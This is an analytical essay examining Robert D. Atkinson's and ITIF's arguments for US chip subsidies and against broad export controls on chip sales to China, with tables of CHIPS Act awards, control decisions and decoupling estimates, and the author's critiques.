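# Robert D. Atkinson on semiconductors, the CHIPS Act and export controls on China

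## Why does Atkinson want the government to back chipmakers?

Robert D. Atkinson is an American technology policy analyst who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, in 2006. He wants the US government to subsidise semiconductor (chip) manufacturing as part of a national strategy against China. He also opposes broad limits on selling chips to China, partly because lost sales weaken the firms that the subsidies support.

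According to ITIF's *Robert D. Atkinson*, he took a doctorate in city and regional planning, worked at Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, ran a state economic council in Rhode Island and then directed the technology project at the Progressive Policy Institute, another Washington think tank. The Clinton, Bush, Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations all appointed him to advisory bodies. On 4 May 2026 ITIF announced that Daniel Castro had succeeded him as president; Atkinson stayed on as a senior fellow. The Chinese critic Su Kui (2026), in *抵抗“中国经济侵略”？*, asserts that Intel, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC help fund ITIF, and treats it as the voice of the American technology industry. Chip firms would gain from much of what Atkinson proposes.

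### How countries divide the work

Making an advanced chip takes three kinds of company. American firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm lead in design, and most of them own no factories. They send their designs to manufacturers, above all to TSMC, which makes most of the world's most advanced processors in Taiwan. Its main rivals are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. The manufacturers depend on tools from a few American, Dutch and Japanese firms. One, ASML in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns.

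The American weakness is in manufacturing. In a 2022 newspaper column, *Turning Point for American Industrial Policy or One-Hit Wonder?*, Atkinson wrote that the US share of world chip production had fallen from 37 percent to 12 percent since 1990. American output may not have shrunk, because world production grew fast over the same period, and the figure leaves out design. The drop does reflect the building of new factories in South Korea, Taiwan and China.

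Atkinson thinks government policy, as well as markets, produced this division. Taiwan's government founded an applied research institute, ITRI, in 1973, and the island's two big contract manufacturers grew out of it, UMC in 1980 and TSMC a few years later. He cited this history in ITIF's *Why the United States Needs a National Advanced Industry and Technology Agency* (2021) as evidence that a state can help build a chip industry.

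### Computer chips and potato chips

Atkinson argues that the government should care what the economy produces as well as whether it grows, because a country can survive without potato chips but needs computer chips. The fullest statement of this general argument is ITIF's *Computer Chips vs. Potato Chips* (2022). The title comes from a remark attributed to Michael Boskin, chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers in 1992, that there is no difference between the two. On that view, the government should care about growth but not try to influence which industries make up the economy.

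Atkinson distinguishes three kinds of policy that he thinks Washington confuses. Growth policy aims to raise output in every sector. Competitiveness policy aims to strengthen traded industries, meaning those that face foreign competition, whichever they are. Strategic-industry policy targets the traded industries that a country needs for its security and would struggle to rebuild if it lost them. He points out that the United States could close its trade deficit by exporting more oil, farm goods and wastepaper and still depend on foreigners for its chips.

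By November 2025 he had turned this into a classification of industries. A press release for his report that month, ITIF's *US "National Power Industries" Are in Deep Jeopardy*, sets out four groups: defence industries, dual-use industries that serve both military and civilian buyers, "enabling" industries that support the other two, and everything else. The first three are the "national power industries", which ITIF later renamed "national economic power industries". They include chips, as a dual-use industry, but not furniture or toys. In a companion study, Meghan Ostertag, a research assistant at ITIF, put the power industries at 22 percent of all US industries.

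Atkinson's category of enabling industries has unclear boundaries. In *The Case for Policy Transformation to Avoid Losing the Techno-Economic-Trade War*, Atkinson (2026) includes cars and heavy construction equipment because they sustain suppliers and skills that weapons makers also use. Many other manufacturers could make the same claim. Chips fit the category much more clearly, since nearly every weapon and vehicle contains them.

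Atkinson says it is only "by luck and happenstance" that markets will produce the capabilities national power requires. An investor who builds a chip factory profits from the chips, but nobody pays the investor for the security the country gains from having the factory (economists call this an externality), so private firms will build too little.

Atkinson thinks the armed forces rely on civilian industry more than people recognize when they say the Pentagon can simply pay for what it needs. The "trusted foundries" that the Defense Department uses supply only a fraction of the chips in US weapons, and the rest come from the commercial market. If that market's American suppliers disappeared, the department would have to finance its own factories, which would make small batches at high cost. This seems to me the best part of his case because it doesn't assume anything about China's intentions.

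Atkinson (2024) told the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability in September 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party cares less about consumers' welfare than about relative power, and spends accordingly. He cited an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Chinese industrial policy cost at least 1.73 percent of GDP, or more than $248 billion, in 2019. He also cited German research that put China's industrial subsidies at three to nine times those of large Western economies. His example of a firm supported by such spending was COMAC, the state aircraft maker, which he thinks could not exist on market terms. He said that because world demand for advanced goods is largely fixed in the short run, Western firms lose each sale that Chinese firms gain.

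That premise doesn't fit chips well at the moment, because AI is driving up demand so fast that producers in several countries can grow at once. His case is also complicated by a table in the testimony showing ITIF's recent ratings of Chinese firms in ten industries. ITIF found rapid progress in eight, but rated semiconductors lowest, as "lagging" with only "modest" progress. The production that America lost went largely to Taiwan and South Korea, which are friendly, so the danger comes mostly from where chips are made. Atkinson partly acknowledged this in 2022, when he wrote that the United States could keep depending on Taiwan as long as China did not invade it.

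Su Kui criticises the measure behind Atkinson's claim to the committee that China was 70 percent more specialised than America in advanced industries. ITIF uses a location quotient, which divides an industry's share of a country's economy by its share of the world economy. On the figures that Su quotes, Taiwan scores 2.1, South Korea 1.77, China 1.36 and the United States 0.88. Taiwan outscores China despite being a smaller industrial power, so the quotient is a poor guide to absolute strength. Su puts China's share of world output in the power industries at 24.9 percent, against 22.3 percent for the United States and 55 percent for America and its allies. These numbers weaken the case that defeat is imminent, but they also help explain why Atkinson wants the allies to act together.

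### Too late to win

In the February 2026 report, Atkinson no longer sought victory over China, writing that it is too late to stop most Chinese power industries, including chips and chipmaking tools, from catching up with the world's leaders. He argued that this is because China's workforce will stay far larger than America's for decades, its forced savings allow more investment than Washington can match, and its one-party government can put industrial power ahead of living standards.

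Atkinson thinks the West can still prevent the loss of its own capabilities. "Avoid losing" means that America and its allies keep enough working factories, engineers and suppliers that China can't coerce them by withholding goods. He argues that domestic spending can only slow the losses, and that stopping them would also require allies to work together and limit Chinese firms' access to their markets. He calls for a "wartime footing" in economic policy that puts competitiveness in these industries above market efficiency, redistribution and climate goals.

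Atkinson is not consistent about the odds of success. In the same report, he predicts that America "still will likely lose" even if it acts boldly, but also says that Western nations "can and must" avoid losing. Perhaps he means that success is possible but unlikely. Either way, he treats bold action as worth the risk because he sees no better option.

### An agency to run the strategy

A government that favours certain industries has to know which ones are in trouble and why. In June 2021 Atkinson proposed a National Advanced Industry and Technology Agency for this purpose, with a budget at least as large as the National Science Foundation's. By his count, more than 50 countries already had something similar. He considered the existing agencies unsuitable because the science foundation's staff care about discovery, the Defense Department's about weapons and the Energy Department's about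 energy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, came closest, but its core work is measurement and standards.

The president would appoint the director, subject to Senate confirmation, and a board of 15 to 20 people would advise, at least two-thirds of them from industry. ITIF's *Establish a National Advanced Industry and Technology Agency* (2021) lists five divisions:

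- data and analysis, to study the strengths and weaknesses of each industry and its supply chains
- advanced industries, which would take over programmes such as chip factory subsidies
- emerging technologies, to fund work in fields such as AI and quantum computing
- innovation systems, to look at whole networks such as health care or construction
- coordination across agencies and governments

A board drawn mainly from industry would know the business but would also have a stake in where the money went. Atkinson defends industry's involvement by arguing that technology policy is too specialised to make without working closely with firms.

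Atkinson's 2024 testimony included a smaller proposal for a National Competitiveness Council in the White House. He wanted to staff it with "productionists", who study firms and technologies, rather than economists who study prices. He was still making the complaint behind both ideas in October 2026, when he published a report on how the government lacks the capacity to analyze industries. The report is one of 19 in ITIF's *National Economic Power Industry Series*.

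### The CHIPS Act and the Super CHIPS credit

The CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress passed in the summer of 2022, set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories in the United States and billions more for research and training (Thomas 2022, *A Semiconductor Strategy for the United States*). Atkinson stressed that companies from allied countries such as South Korea were eligible for the grants, and that the purpose was to offset what other governments pay. The Act also created an investment tax credit that lets chipmakers subtract 25 percent of their spending on qualifying equipment from their tax bills.

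Atkinson had urged Congress to pass the CHIPS Act, and a month later he asked in a column whether it was a turning point or a one-hit wonder. His other writing suggests that a turning point would require a strategy that covered aircraft, machine tools and medicines as well as chips, and that continued after alarm about China subsided. ITIF's *A Techno-Economic Agenda for the Next Administration* (2024) described the Act as a step in the right direction that did not go "nearly far enough".

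Atkinson's "Super CHIPS" credit would go further. In the 2024 testimony, he proposed giving firms in a set of advanced industries a 25 percent credit on machinery, buildings and equipment for five years. ITIF describes it as "another 25 percent tax credit", open to American and allied firms.

Suppose a chipmaker and an aircraft maker each buy $100 million of equipment for an American factory. The chip credit in the 2022 law cuts the chipmaker's tax bill by $25 million and gives the aircraft maker nothing. A Super CHIPS credit would save the aircraft maker $25 million too. The proposal leaves open whether the chipmaker could claim both credits on the same purchase. If it could, the government would cover $50 million, half the cost; otherwise the chipmaker would still save $25 million.

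The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, has since raised the chip credit to 35 percent for property that enters service after 2025. It kept the rule that construction must begin by the end of 2026. The chipmaker in the example would now save $35 million, or $60 million with both credits. ITIF noted that the law's more general help for investment focused on facilities, which made it narrower than the credit ITIF had asked for.

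### What the Act had produced by late 2026

The Commerce Department made the large factory awards first, signing final agreements in November 2024 worth up to $7.86 billion for Intel and up to $6.6 billion for TSMC. TSMC's first Arizona plant began volume production around the end of that year. By 2026 officials were also revising older deals. Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries’ CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment* reports that in October they let GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer, move up to $955 million of its existing award to plants in New York and Vermont. The company agreed to raise its own spending at those plants to $5 billion, and its total award did not increase.

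The new money announced in the second half of 2026 went mostly to research:

| Date (2026) | Recipients | Maximum amount | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Seven firms, including GlobalFoundries and Kepler | $874 million | Letters of intent |
| September | Five quantum computing projects | $775 million | Final awards |
| October | Four firms working on power chips, fusion electronics and materials | $389 million | Letters of intent |
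| November | Diraq | $38 million | Final award |

The July round of CHIPS Act funding was $874 million (Jamison, *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives*, 2026), the September round $775 million (Hsiao, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*, 2026), and the October round up to $389 million (Evertiq, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*, 2026). The figure for the fourth round is from NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026). The biggest October recipient, at up to $175 million, was the fusion company Helion Energy, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *美國晶片法案注資3.89億美元 強化能源國防半導體研發* (2026). Together the four rounds come to about $2.1 billion, $813 million of it in final awards, and will add little factory capacity soon.

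The government has also become a shareholder. In August 2025 Trump announced that it would take 10 percent of Intel in return for roughly $11 billion in federal subsidies, and the seven firms in the July 2026 round also had to give up minority stakes (Nazzaro 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). Todd Young, the Republican senator who drafted the foundation of the Act, objected that Congress had never intended the government to take a major stake in any large company. Atkinson wrote in his 2022 paper that good industrial policy does not choose individual firms as national champions unless they are the only ones in a critical industry. Intel might qualify for that exception as the only American-owned maker of the most advanced processors, but it is harder to see how all seven of the other firms would.

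Atkinson is unimpressed by the wider results. In October 2026 he wrote that investment in chips and data centres was booming while manufacturing output was not growing, and in November he urged policymakers to look beyond AI to other advanced industries. He has also criticised the Trump administration for cutting industrial programmes that he would expand.

### The economists' objection

Many economists expected the subsidies to fail. Days before the Act became law, de Rugy (2022) argued in *What to Expect From Washington’s Latest Industrial Policy* that industrial policy was another name for corporate welfare and called its results "wasteful, unfair, unsuccessful and unjustified". In this view, politicians reward influential firms, taxpayers bear the losses, and the industry becomes no more competitive.

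Atkinson had answered most of these objections in the 2022 paper. He argued that critics generalise from selected failures, when a fair test would sample all projects. His example was Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt after receiving a federal loan. Critics cite it constantly, but the loan programme as a whole lost under 3 percent of its money. He added that some failures should be expected, since the government's role is to take risks that private investors refuse. On political interference, he pointed to technology programmes at NIST that professionals had run without it.

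The point about sampling is fair. The loan figure is weaker evidence than Atkinson needs, because a borrower can repay in full without the country gaining a lasting lead. He was also too quick to say that virtually all the critical studies come from people committed to finding failure. That may be true, but it doesn't show that their findings are wrong. He conceded that once some industries count as strategic, every industry will lobby for the label, and he advised critics to help design better programmes.

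More recent doubts are about whether the wider strategy could be carried out. Su expects financiers and scientists to resist the domestic reforms and allies to reject a plan that puts American interests first. Atkinson himself says few people in Washington are considering changes on the scale he wants.

De Rugy complained that subsidies don't deliver the supremacy that politicians promise. As of 2026, Atkinson no longer promises it. He now defends subsidies as a way to keep an industry that the country may need in a crisis, and accepts that this means spare capacity and higher costs. An economist could agree with the principle and still ask how much of this protection to pay for, and the February 2026 report gives no figure.

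## Why does he oppose broad limits on chip sales to China?

Atkinson argues that American chip firms need Chinese customers to help pay for the research that keeps them ahead, and that cutting China off makes it build its own industry sooner. He accepts some narrow controls but opposes limits on a wide range of commercial chips because he thinks such limits hurt American firms more than they hurt China.

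### The controls since 2022

Washington has changed the rules for AI chips repeatedly. The main decisions appear in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) and, for the latest ones, in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026):

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts sales of advanced AI chips and of the tools to make them |
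| October 2023 | It extends the limits to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall below the first thresholds |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of the H20, a later Nvidia chip designed for China |
| July and August 2025 | It reverses the ban, then grants licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers |
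| January 2026 | Officials begin to review H200 applications case by case, and chips that pass through the United States on the way to China incur a 25 percent tariff |

Nvidia's redesigns explain part of this sequence. After the 2022 rules covered its A100 and H100 chips, Nvidia offered China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The 2023 rules covered those too, because the new limits were based on a chip's total processing performance and its performance per unit of area. Nvidia then made the H20, a cut-down H100 suited to running AI models.

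The 25 percent levy is an import tariff, which is possible because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. An import tariff may avoid a legal problem with the earlier deal. The Congressional Research Service had noted that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which might rule out the 15 percent share.

ITIF complained in *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* that the reversals left chipmakers with no predictable policy to plan around. It welcomed the decision to let more advanced chips into China but opposed the government taking a share of the revenue.

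US approval has led to few sales. American officials approved ten Chinese buyers, and the first Nvidia H200 chips reached two of them in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Beijing still withheld approval for large imports. By early November, about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping licensed data-centre chips to China.

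Congress may soon tighten the rules again. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them in December (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). One measure would bar sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

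### Why chipmakers need large markets

Atkinson's economic argument starts from the difference between fixed and marginal costs. A chip firm must pay for research, design and machinery before it sells anything, but each additional chip costs comparatively little. In ITIF's July 2023 *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive*, he quoted a McKinsey estimate that designing a chip costs about $540 million at the 5-nanometre generation, compared with $175 million at the older 10-nanometre one.

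He illustrated the point with an imaginary firm that has fixed costs of $400,000 and spends another $10,000 to make each unit. The firm makes a $50,000 profit if it sells 100 units but loses $62,500 if export controls limit it to 75.

Atkinson gives the price as $14,450, but these results fit a price of $14,500. At $14,500, 75 units bring in $1,087,500 and cost $1,150,000 to make, including fixed costs, while 100 units bring in $1,450,000 and cost $1,400,000. Each sale contributes $4,500 towards the fixed costs, so the firm breaks even at about 89 units. At $14,450, the firm would lose $66,250 on 75 units and make a profit of $45,000 on 100.

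Atkinson then supposes that the firm must put 20 percent of its revenue into new research to stay competitive. That takes $2,900 from each sale and leaves $1,600 towards fixed costs. The firm must now sell 250 units to cover its $400,000 in fixed costs and break even.

The example shows that losing a quarter of its customers can make a profitable firm unprofitable, but not that this is likely, because Atkinson chose numbers that put the firm close to break-even. Once he adds the cost of research, the firm would lose $240,000 even if it sold 100 units, so it would fail even if there were no export controls. He also assumes that nobody else would buy the units that China can't.

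### The wider case against the controls

In October 2023, as the Biden administration prepared to tighten its rules, Atkinson warned of a "death spiral" for chipmakers in ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness*. Lower sales, he argued, lead to less research, which leads to worse chips and still lower sales. Chipmakers lost less than 1 percent of the world market when Russia was cut off, he wrote, but China accounts for about a third of it.

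Firms would also lose feedback from customers. A factory that uses an American tool tells the supplier what to improve. If it switches to a Chinese tool, a Chinese supplier gets that feedback instead.

Atkinson expected China to retaliate, and it has. By 2023 it had restricted purchases from the American memory chipmaker Micron and limited exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It went further in 2025. The Congressional Research Service reports that Washington dropped its licence requirement for chip design software that July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. This is good evidence for this part of his case, because it shows China had enough leverage to get at least one control removed.

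His main example of growing self-sufficiency was Huawei, the Chinese phone and telecoms company. It had just released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip, made on older equipment, even though the 2022 controls aimed to keep Chinese factories from making chips that advanced. Atkinson cited an estimate that Huawei's switch to its own chips would cost Qualcomm $11.8 billion in sales in 2024. Some people dismissed the chip because its yield, the share of chips that work, was reportedly low. He replied that a low yield only raises the price, which the Chinese government will gladly subsidise, and that yields improve with practice.

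He added that a self-sufficient China would be harder to deter. While China needs American chips, Washington can threaten to withhold them in response to armed aggression, and withholding them now would waste that threat. But China can weaken this leverage by preparing for a cut-off. Conditions its antitrust regulator set in 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors, which would help them build a stockpile.

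Atkinson also doubted that the controls would do much to restrain China's armed forces. Citing the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, he wrote that most weapons don't use the restricted chips. He allowed for exceptions, such as supercomputers that model nuclear explosions.

I think he gives these exceptions too little weight. American officials want to limit China's military use of computing and AI, which often takes place outside the weapons themselves. In July 2025 the American design software company Cadence pleaded guilty over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, which the Commerce Department had blacklisted in 2015 for supporting supercomputing and related nuclear work.

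Finally, Atkinson thought it contradictory to subsidise chipmakers through the CHIPS Act while reducing their sales. He compared it to subsidising tobacco farmers while taxing cigarettes. The comparison fits Intel and Micron, which build factories in America, better than it fits Nvidia, because the H200s Nvidia sells to China come from Taiwan.

### ITIF's model of a complete break

ITIF quantified the argument in November 2025 in *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), which estimated what would happen if American chip firms lost some or all of their Chinese sales. Trelysa Long, an ITIF policy analyst, wrote the study with guidance from Atkinson.

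American firms supplied 50.7 percent of the $151 billion of chips that China bought in 2024, or about $77 billion. Long subtracts part of that revenue from American firms and divides it among other countries' firms according to their existing shares of the world market for each type of chip. To estimate the lost research spending, Long assumes that American firms keep spending 17.7 percent of their revenue on research, as they did in 2024.

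| Scenario | Chinese revenue lost | Sales lost in first year | Research lost | Gain to mainland Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full decoupling | 100% | $77 billion | $14 billion | $9 billion |
| Considerable decoupling | 50% | $38 billion | $7 billion | $5 billion |
| Partial decoupling | 25% | $19 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Blacklisting of specific firms | 10% | $8 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

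The $77 billion is an estimate for full decoupling, which is hypothetical. Long notes that Washington has imposed only a limited set of controls, so the figure does not measure their cost.

Even in that extreme case, only about 12 percent of the lost sales would go to mainland Chinese firms. About $62 billion would go to firms in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the European Union. The lost sales would hurt American companies, but this split weakens Atkinson's claim that every dollar of American sales in China is a dollar less for the Chinese.

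The $9 billion estimate could be too low. Long assumes Washington doesn't use the rule that lets it block foreign products made with American technology, although it has used that rule against Huawei since 2020. If allied firms couldn't sell to China either, Chinese firms would face less competition. Beijing might also steer buyers towards domestic suppliers, regardless of those suppliers' current market share.

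The model doesn't test the death spiral either, because in it lower research spending never reduces later sales. ITIF still projects that ten years after a complete break, American firms would hold about 40 percent of the world market, against 48 percent without one, and would spend $78 billion a year on research, up from $56 billion in 2024. If Atkinson is right about the spiral, these figures are too optimistic.

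### Nvidia's growth without China

Atkinson's argument depends on American firms being unable to replace their Chinese customers. If chips are in short supply, the firms can sell the ones barred from China to other buyers.

This seems to be what happened to Nvidia. Its revenue was about $5.9 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2022, just after the first controls. In the same quarter of 2026, it reported $115.8 billion, nearly 20 times as much. Licensed data-centre chips for China brought in $2.4 billion of that, or 2 percent. The company expects about $130 billion in the next quarter. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that this forecast includes no data-centre revenue from China.

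Nvidia is also far from the break-even point in Atkinson's example. It keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for production, so sales of roughly $12 billion would have covered its $9.2 billion in operating expenses, which include research.

More Chinese revenue also might not have led to much more research. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research, fell from about 10 percent of revenue to 8 percent over the past year, so its research spending must have been well below the fixed 17.7 percent of revenue assumed in ITIF's model. The company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, about three times its operating expenses.

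Nvidia might have grown faster with free access to China, and its position is unusual. A firm with spare capacity and strong foreign competitors would find Chinese customers harder to replace, and so could Nvidia if spending on AI fell. For now, though, there is little evidence from Nvidia, the company the chip controls affect most, that they deprive American research of funding.

### Intel's interest and America's

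Many of the companies with a stake in this debate fund ITIF. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Intel, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Samsung, TSMC, Texas Instruments, Infineon and the Semiconductor Industry Association among donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. The list confirms Su Kui's claim about the three firms he named. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are also donors, but they buy AI chips and might benefit if Chinese companies couldn't compete for them.

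To answer the suspicion that he is defending corporate profits, Atkinson argues that Intel, Micron and Qualcomm would still want to sell more to China if the state owned them, to stay ahead of Chinese rivals. He adapted a remark associated with a former head of General Motors, writing that what is in Intel's interest is often in America's.

"Often" is reasonable here, but his own case for subsidies shows when companies' interests conflict with the country's. If private firms build too few factories because nobody pays them for the security benefits, they will also sell too much to China, because they don't bear the harm to security. A state-owned Intel would have to weigh that harm against its profits.

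The government has since gained its own financial interest through its stake in Intel and its share of Nvidia's H20 revenue. Some former officials objected that the government was trading national security decisions for money or trade concessions.

### How much have the controls sped China up?

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. In 2014, its government adopted a plan to lead the world in every part of the business by 2030. The controls may therefore have sped up the effort, but they didn't start it.

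Beijing's treatment of the H200 makes it harder to blame Washington for lost sales. AsiaOne reports that several large Chinese internet companies have obtained about 10,000 of the chips each. Demand for computing power is growing, but the government has restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology. Atkinson could reply that Beijing learned from years of controls not to rely on American suppliers. That is plausible, but if so, lifting the controls now wouldn't bring back the market he wants to keep.

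Chinese chipmakers appear to be making real progress. Huawei followed its phone chip with the Ascend line of AI processors, and Changxin Memory Technologies is working on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. But Chinese firms made only 4.5 percent of world chip sales in 2024, and ITIF itself rates the industry as lagging. China has reportedly pressed Washington to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory, which suggests the limits hurt.

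Some of the progress also came through gaps in the controls. The Commerce Department concluded in May 2025 that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of American rules, and Changxin could still buy American chipmaking tools because it wasn't on the department's blacklist. Critics such as Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of protecting loopholes that China exploits. These critics see China's advances as a reason to enforce the rules better, while Atkinson sees them as a sign that broad controls don't work.

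Atkinson's most persuasive remaining point is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a large home market to grow in. But to make more chips, Huawei also needs factories that can produce them in volume. Those factories depend on chipmaking tools, and Atkinson is more willing to accept controls on those tools.

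## Which controls does he accept, and what does he ask of allies?

Atkinson accepts export controls on products that China can neither copy soon nor buy from another country. He set out this test in the October 2023 ITIF article where he warned of a death spiral for chipmakers. He added that Washington should relax a control once Chinese firms come close to making the product themselves.

Atkinson's reason for relaxing controls is that Chinese firms copy and re-engineer foreign chipmaking tools. A ban keeps a tool out of Chinese factories while those firms are far from copying it. Once they have a usable copy, he argues, a ban only pushes the factories to buy that copy, so the American supplier loses customers to a Chinese competitor.

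### Three products

ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, passes Atkinson's test because no other company sells one. The Dutch government has blocked sales to China since 2019, when the first Trump administration persuaded it to. Ball (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Export Control Loopholes* that many people consider the ban the most important barrier to China making leading-edge chips. By Atkinson's test, the ban should stay until Chinese engineers come close to building their own machine.

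Atkinson gave chip-testing equipment as an example of a product that fails the test. The rule barred American firms from selling it to China but did not cover Japanese firms, and China already had some ability to make it. Because of that ability, the equipment would have failed the first half of the test even if Japan had joined the ban.

AI chips are the hardest case. American companies design the most powerful ones, so China can't buy an equivalent elsewhere. Huawei makes AI processors, but they are weaker than Nvidia's best and it struggles to make enough of them. A control on AI chips fails his test if "copy" means producing a chip that does roughly the same job, which China has already done, but passes if it means matching Nvidia's performance and volume. Atkinson didn't say which he meant, but he objected to controls on "a wide array of semiconductors used mostly for commercial purposes",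 which suggests he meant the first.

Supporters of tighter controls can object that relaxing them as China advances rewards copying. Atkinson could answer that the copier gets no reward, because it suddenly faces a better foreign rival. That is true only if Chinese factories are free to choose the foreign product, and Beijing's limits on H200 imports show they may not be. It is also hard to judge when China is "close", because a prototype can be years away from a machine that runs reliably in a factory, and the toolmakers who want their sales back would be among those advising Washington.

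### The March 2026 report

In *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2*, Atkinson, Rodrigo Balbontin, Eli Clemens and Stephen Ezell (2026) offer more than 100 recommendations for slowing China's advance. They reject the common view in Washington that America need only improve its own performance, and they don't expect to change Chinese policy. They judge each measure by whether it holds back China's power industries without harming American firms.

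They therefore argue that decoupling "makes sense" when it means moving factories out of China, but that when it means cutting off most sales, it "just cedes the Chinese market to Chinese firms".

The ITIF report keeps the 2023 test for export controls but makes it harder for the government to meet. Under the new version, the Commerce Department should be "certain that China cannot get similar technology domestically or from another country", and should otherwise let American firms sell. Requiring certainty raises the standard of proof, and the word "similar" makes it easier for a Chinese product to count as a substitute, so Huawei's processors could rule out a control on Nvidia's even if Huawei's are worse. The report doesn't repeat the rule about relaxing controls, but a control would lose its justification once China had a similar product.

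Atkinson and his colleagues are tougher on enforcement. They want the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, to use commercial tracking software to find middlemen who resell restricted goods to China. The bureau would refer these middlemen to prosecutors and help the Pentagon deny them contracts.

Their main evidence against relying on controls is Huawei, which Washington put on its export blacklist in 2019. Its share of the world telecom equipment market rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent by 2024, while American suppliers lost more than $33 billion in sales to it between 2021 and 2024. They conclude that the controls "backfired". But market share in telecom equipment is weak evidence of whether Huawei can make advanced chips. They also write that Huawei had prepared for a cut-off since 2012 and received heavy state support,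 so it might have grown faster without the controls.

Most of the recommendations concern other ways of slowing China:

| Area | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Chips | Widen a ban, due in fiscal 2028, on federal purchases of electronics containing chips from certain Chinese makers; resist pressure to import Chinese memory chips during the current shortage |
| Chipmaking tools and design software | Nothing specific, so the general test applies |
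| Investment | Screen Chinese venture capital and new facilities as well as takeovers; stop public pension funds investing in China |
| Know-how | Deny federal research money to universities that take Chinese research funding; require disclosure of partnerships; screen students more carefully; spend more on counterintelligence |
| Allied production in China | Create a $10 billion fund to bring factories home; work with allies to build up one or two rival manufacturing centres, perhaps in Mexico or India |

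Atkinson gives no specific advice on chipmaking tools and design software. This is a serious gap, because his test supports controls there more clearly than anywhere else. American firms dominate design software, yet in 2025 Washington traded away its licence requirement for exporting it to China.

The recommendations on know-how are selective. Atkinson and his colleagues oppose a general ban on Chinese students, partly because many stay in the United States. They cite a study that found that of 100 Chinese AI researchers studying there in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

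They also want Washington to review joint ventures that American firms form in China, since Beijing can use these to obtain technology. But they support this only if at least Europe and Japan adopt similar rules. Otherwise, they expect European and Japanese firms to take the business.

### Why allies might not cooperate

Atkinson and his colleagues describe this problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly although both would do better by cooperating. If America and Japan can both make a machine and both refuse to sell it to China, China goes without. If only America refuses, Japan takes America's customers and China still gets the machine. Each country therefore has a reason to sell, whatever the other does.

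They think only Washington can solve this, by offering deals that make other countries choose "Western freedom or vassal status to China". They add that this seems unlikely for now.

The comparison assumes that allies would rather all refuse than all sell, which may not be true. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Cold War export controls, argues that the United States has more at stake than its partners in the military rivalry with China, while Europe and East Asia have more at stake in trade. An ally that would prefer everyone to keep selling doesn't want a joint refusal, so Washington would have to offer it something in return for joining one.

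### Replacing the Chinese market

Atkinson wants to offer allies a larger shared market. He wrote *The Missing Piece in America's Strategy for Techno-Economic Rivalry with China* (2023) with Liza Tobin, then at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group. They proposed "pooling" demand, with allies buying more advanced goods from one another and fewer from China, especially in industries with high fixed costs, such as chips and aircraft.

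Governments would do this through trade agreements, tariffs on goods that China sells below cost, and their own purchasing. They would also offer export credits to help firms pushed out by China find other buyers. Atkinson and Tobin saw this as an addition to domestic subsidies and export controls. They called existing protective measures, including controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools, "important". Atkinson described them less favorably in his own article that month.

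Atkinson's cost example of an imaginary chip firm shows how pooling is meant to work. Export controls leave the firm about 14 sales short of breaking even. If allied customers bought those 14 units from it instead of from a Chinese rival, it would cover its costs.

Pooling works only if Chinese rivals have enough allied customers to lose. They do in solar panels and telecom equipment, but Chinese firms made only 4.5 percent of world chip sales in 2024, or less than $30 billion, and some of those sales were in China. Even if American firms took all of them, they would not replace the $77 billion of chips they sold to China that year. Pooling could do more to prevent future losses in older kinds of chips, where Atkinson and Tobin feared that Chinese expansion would shrink American revenue.

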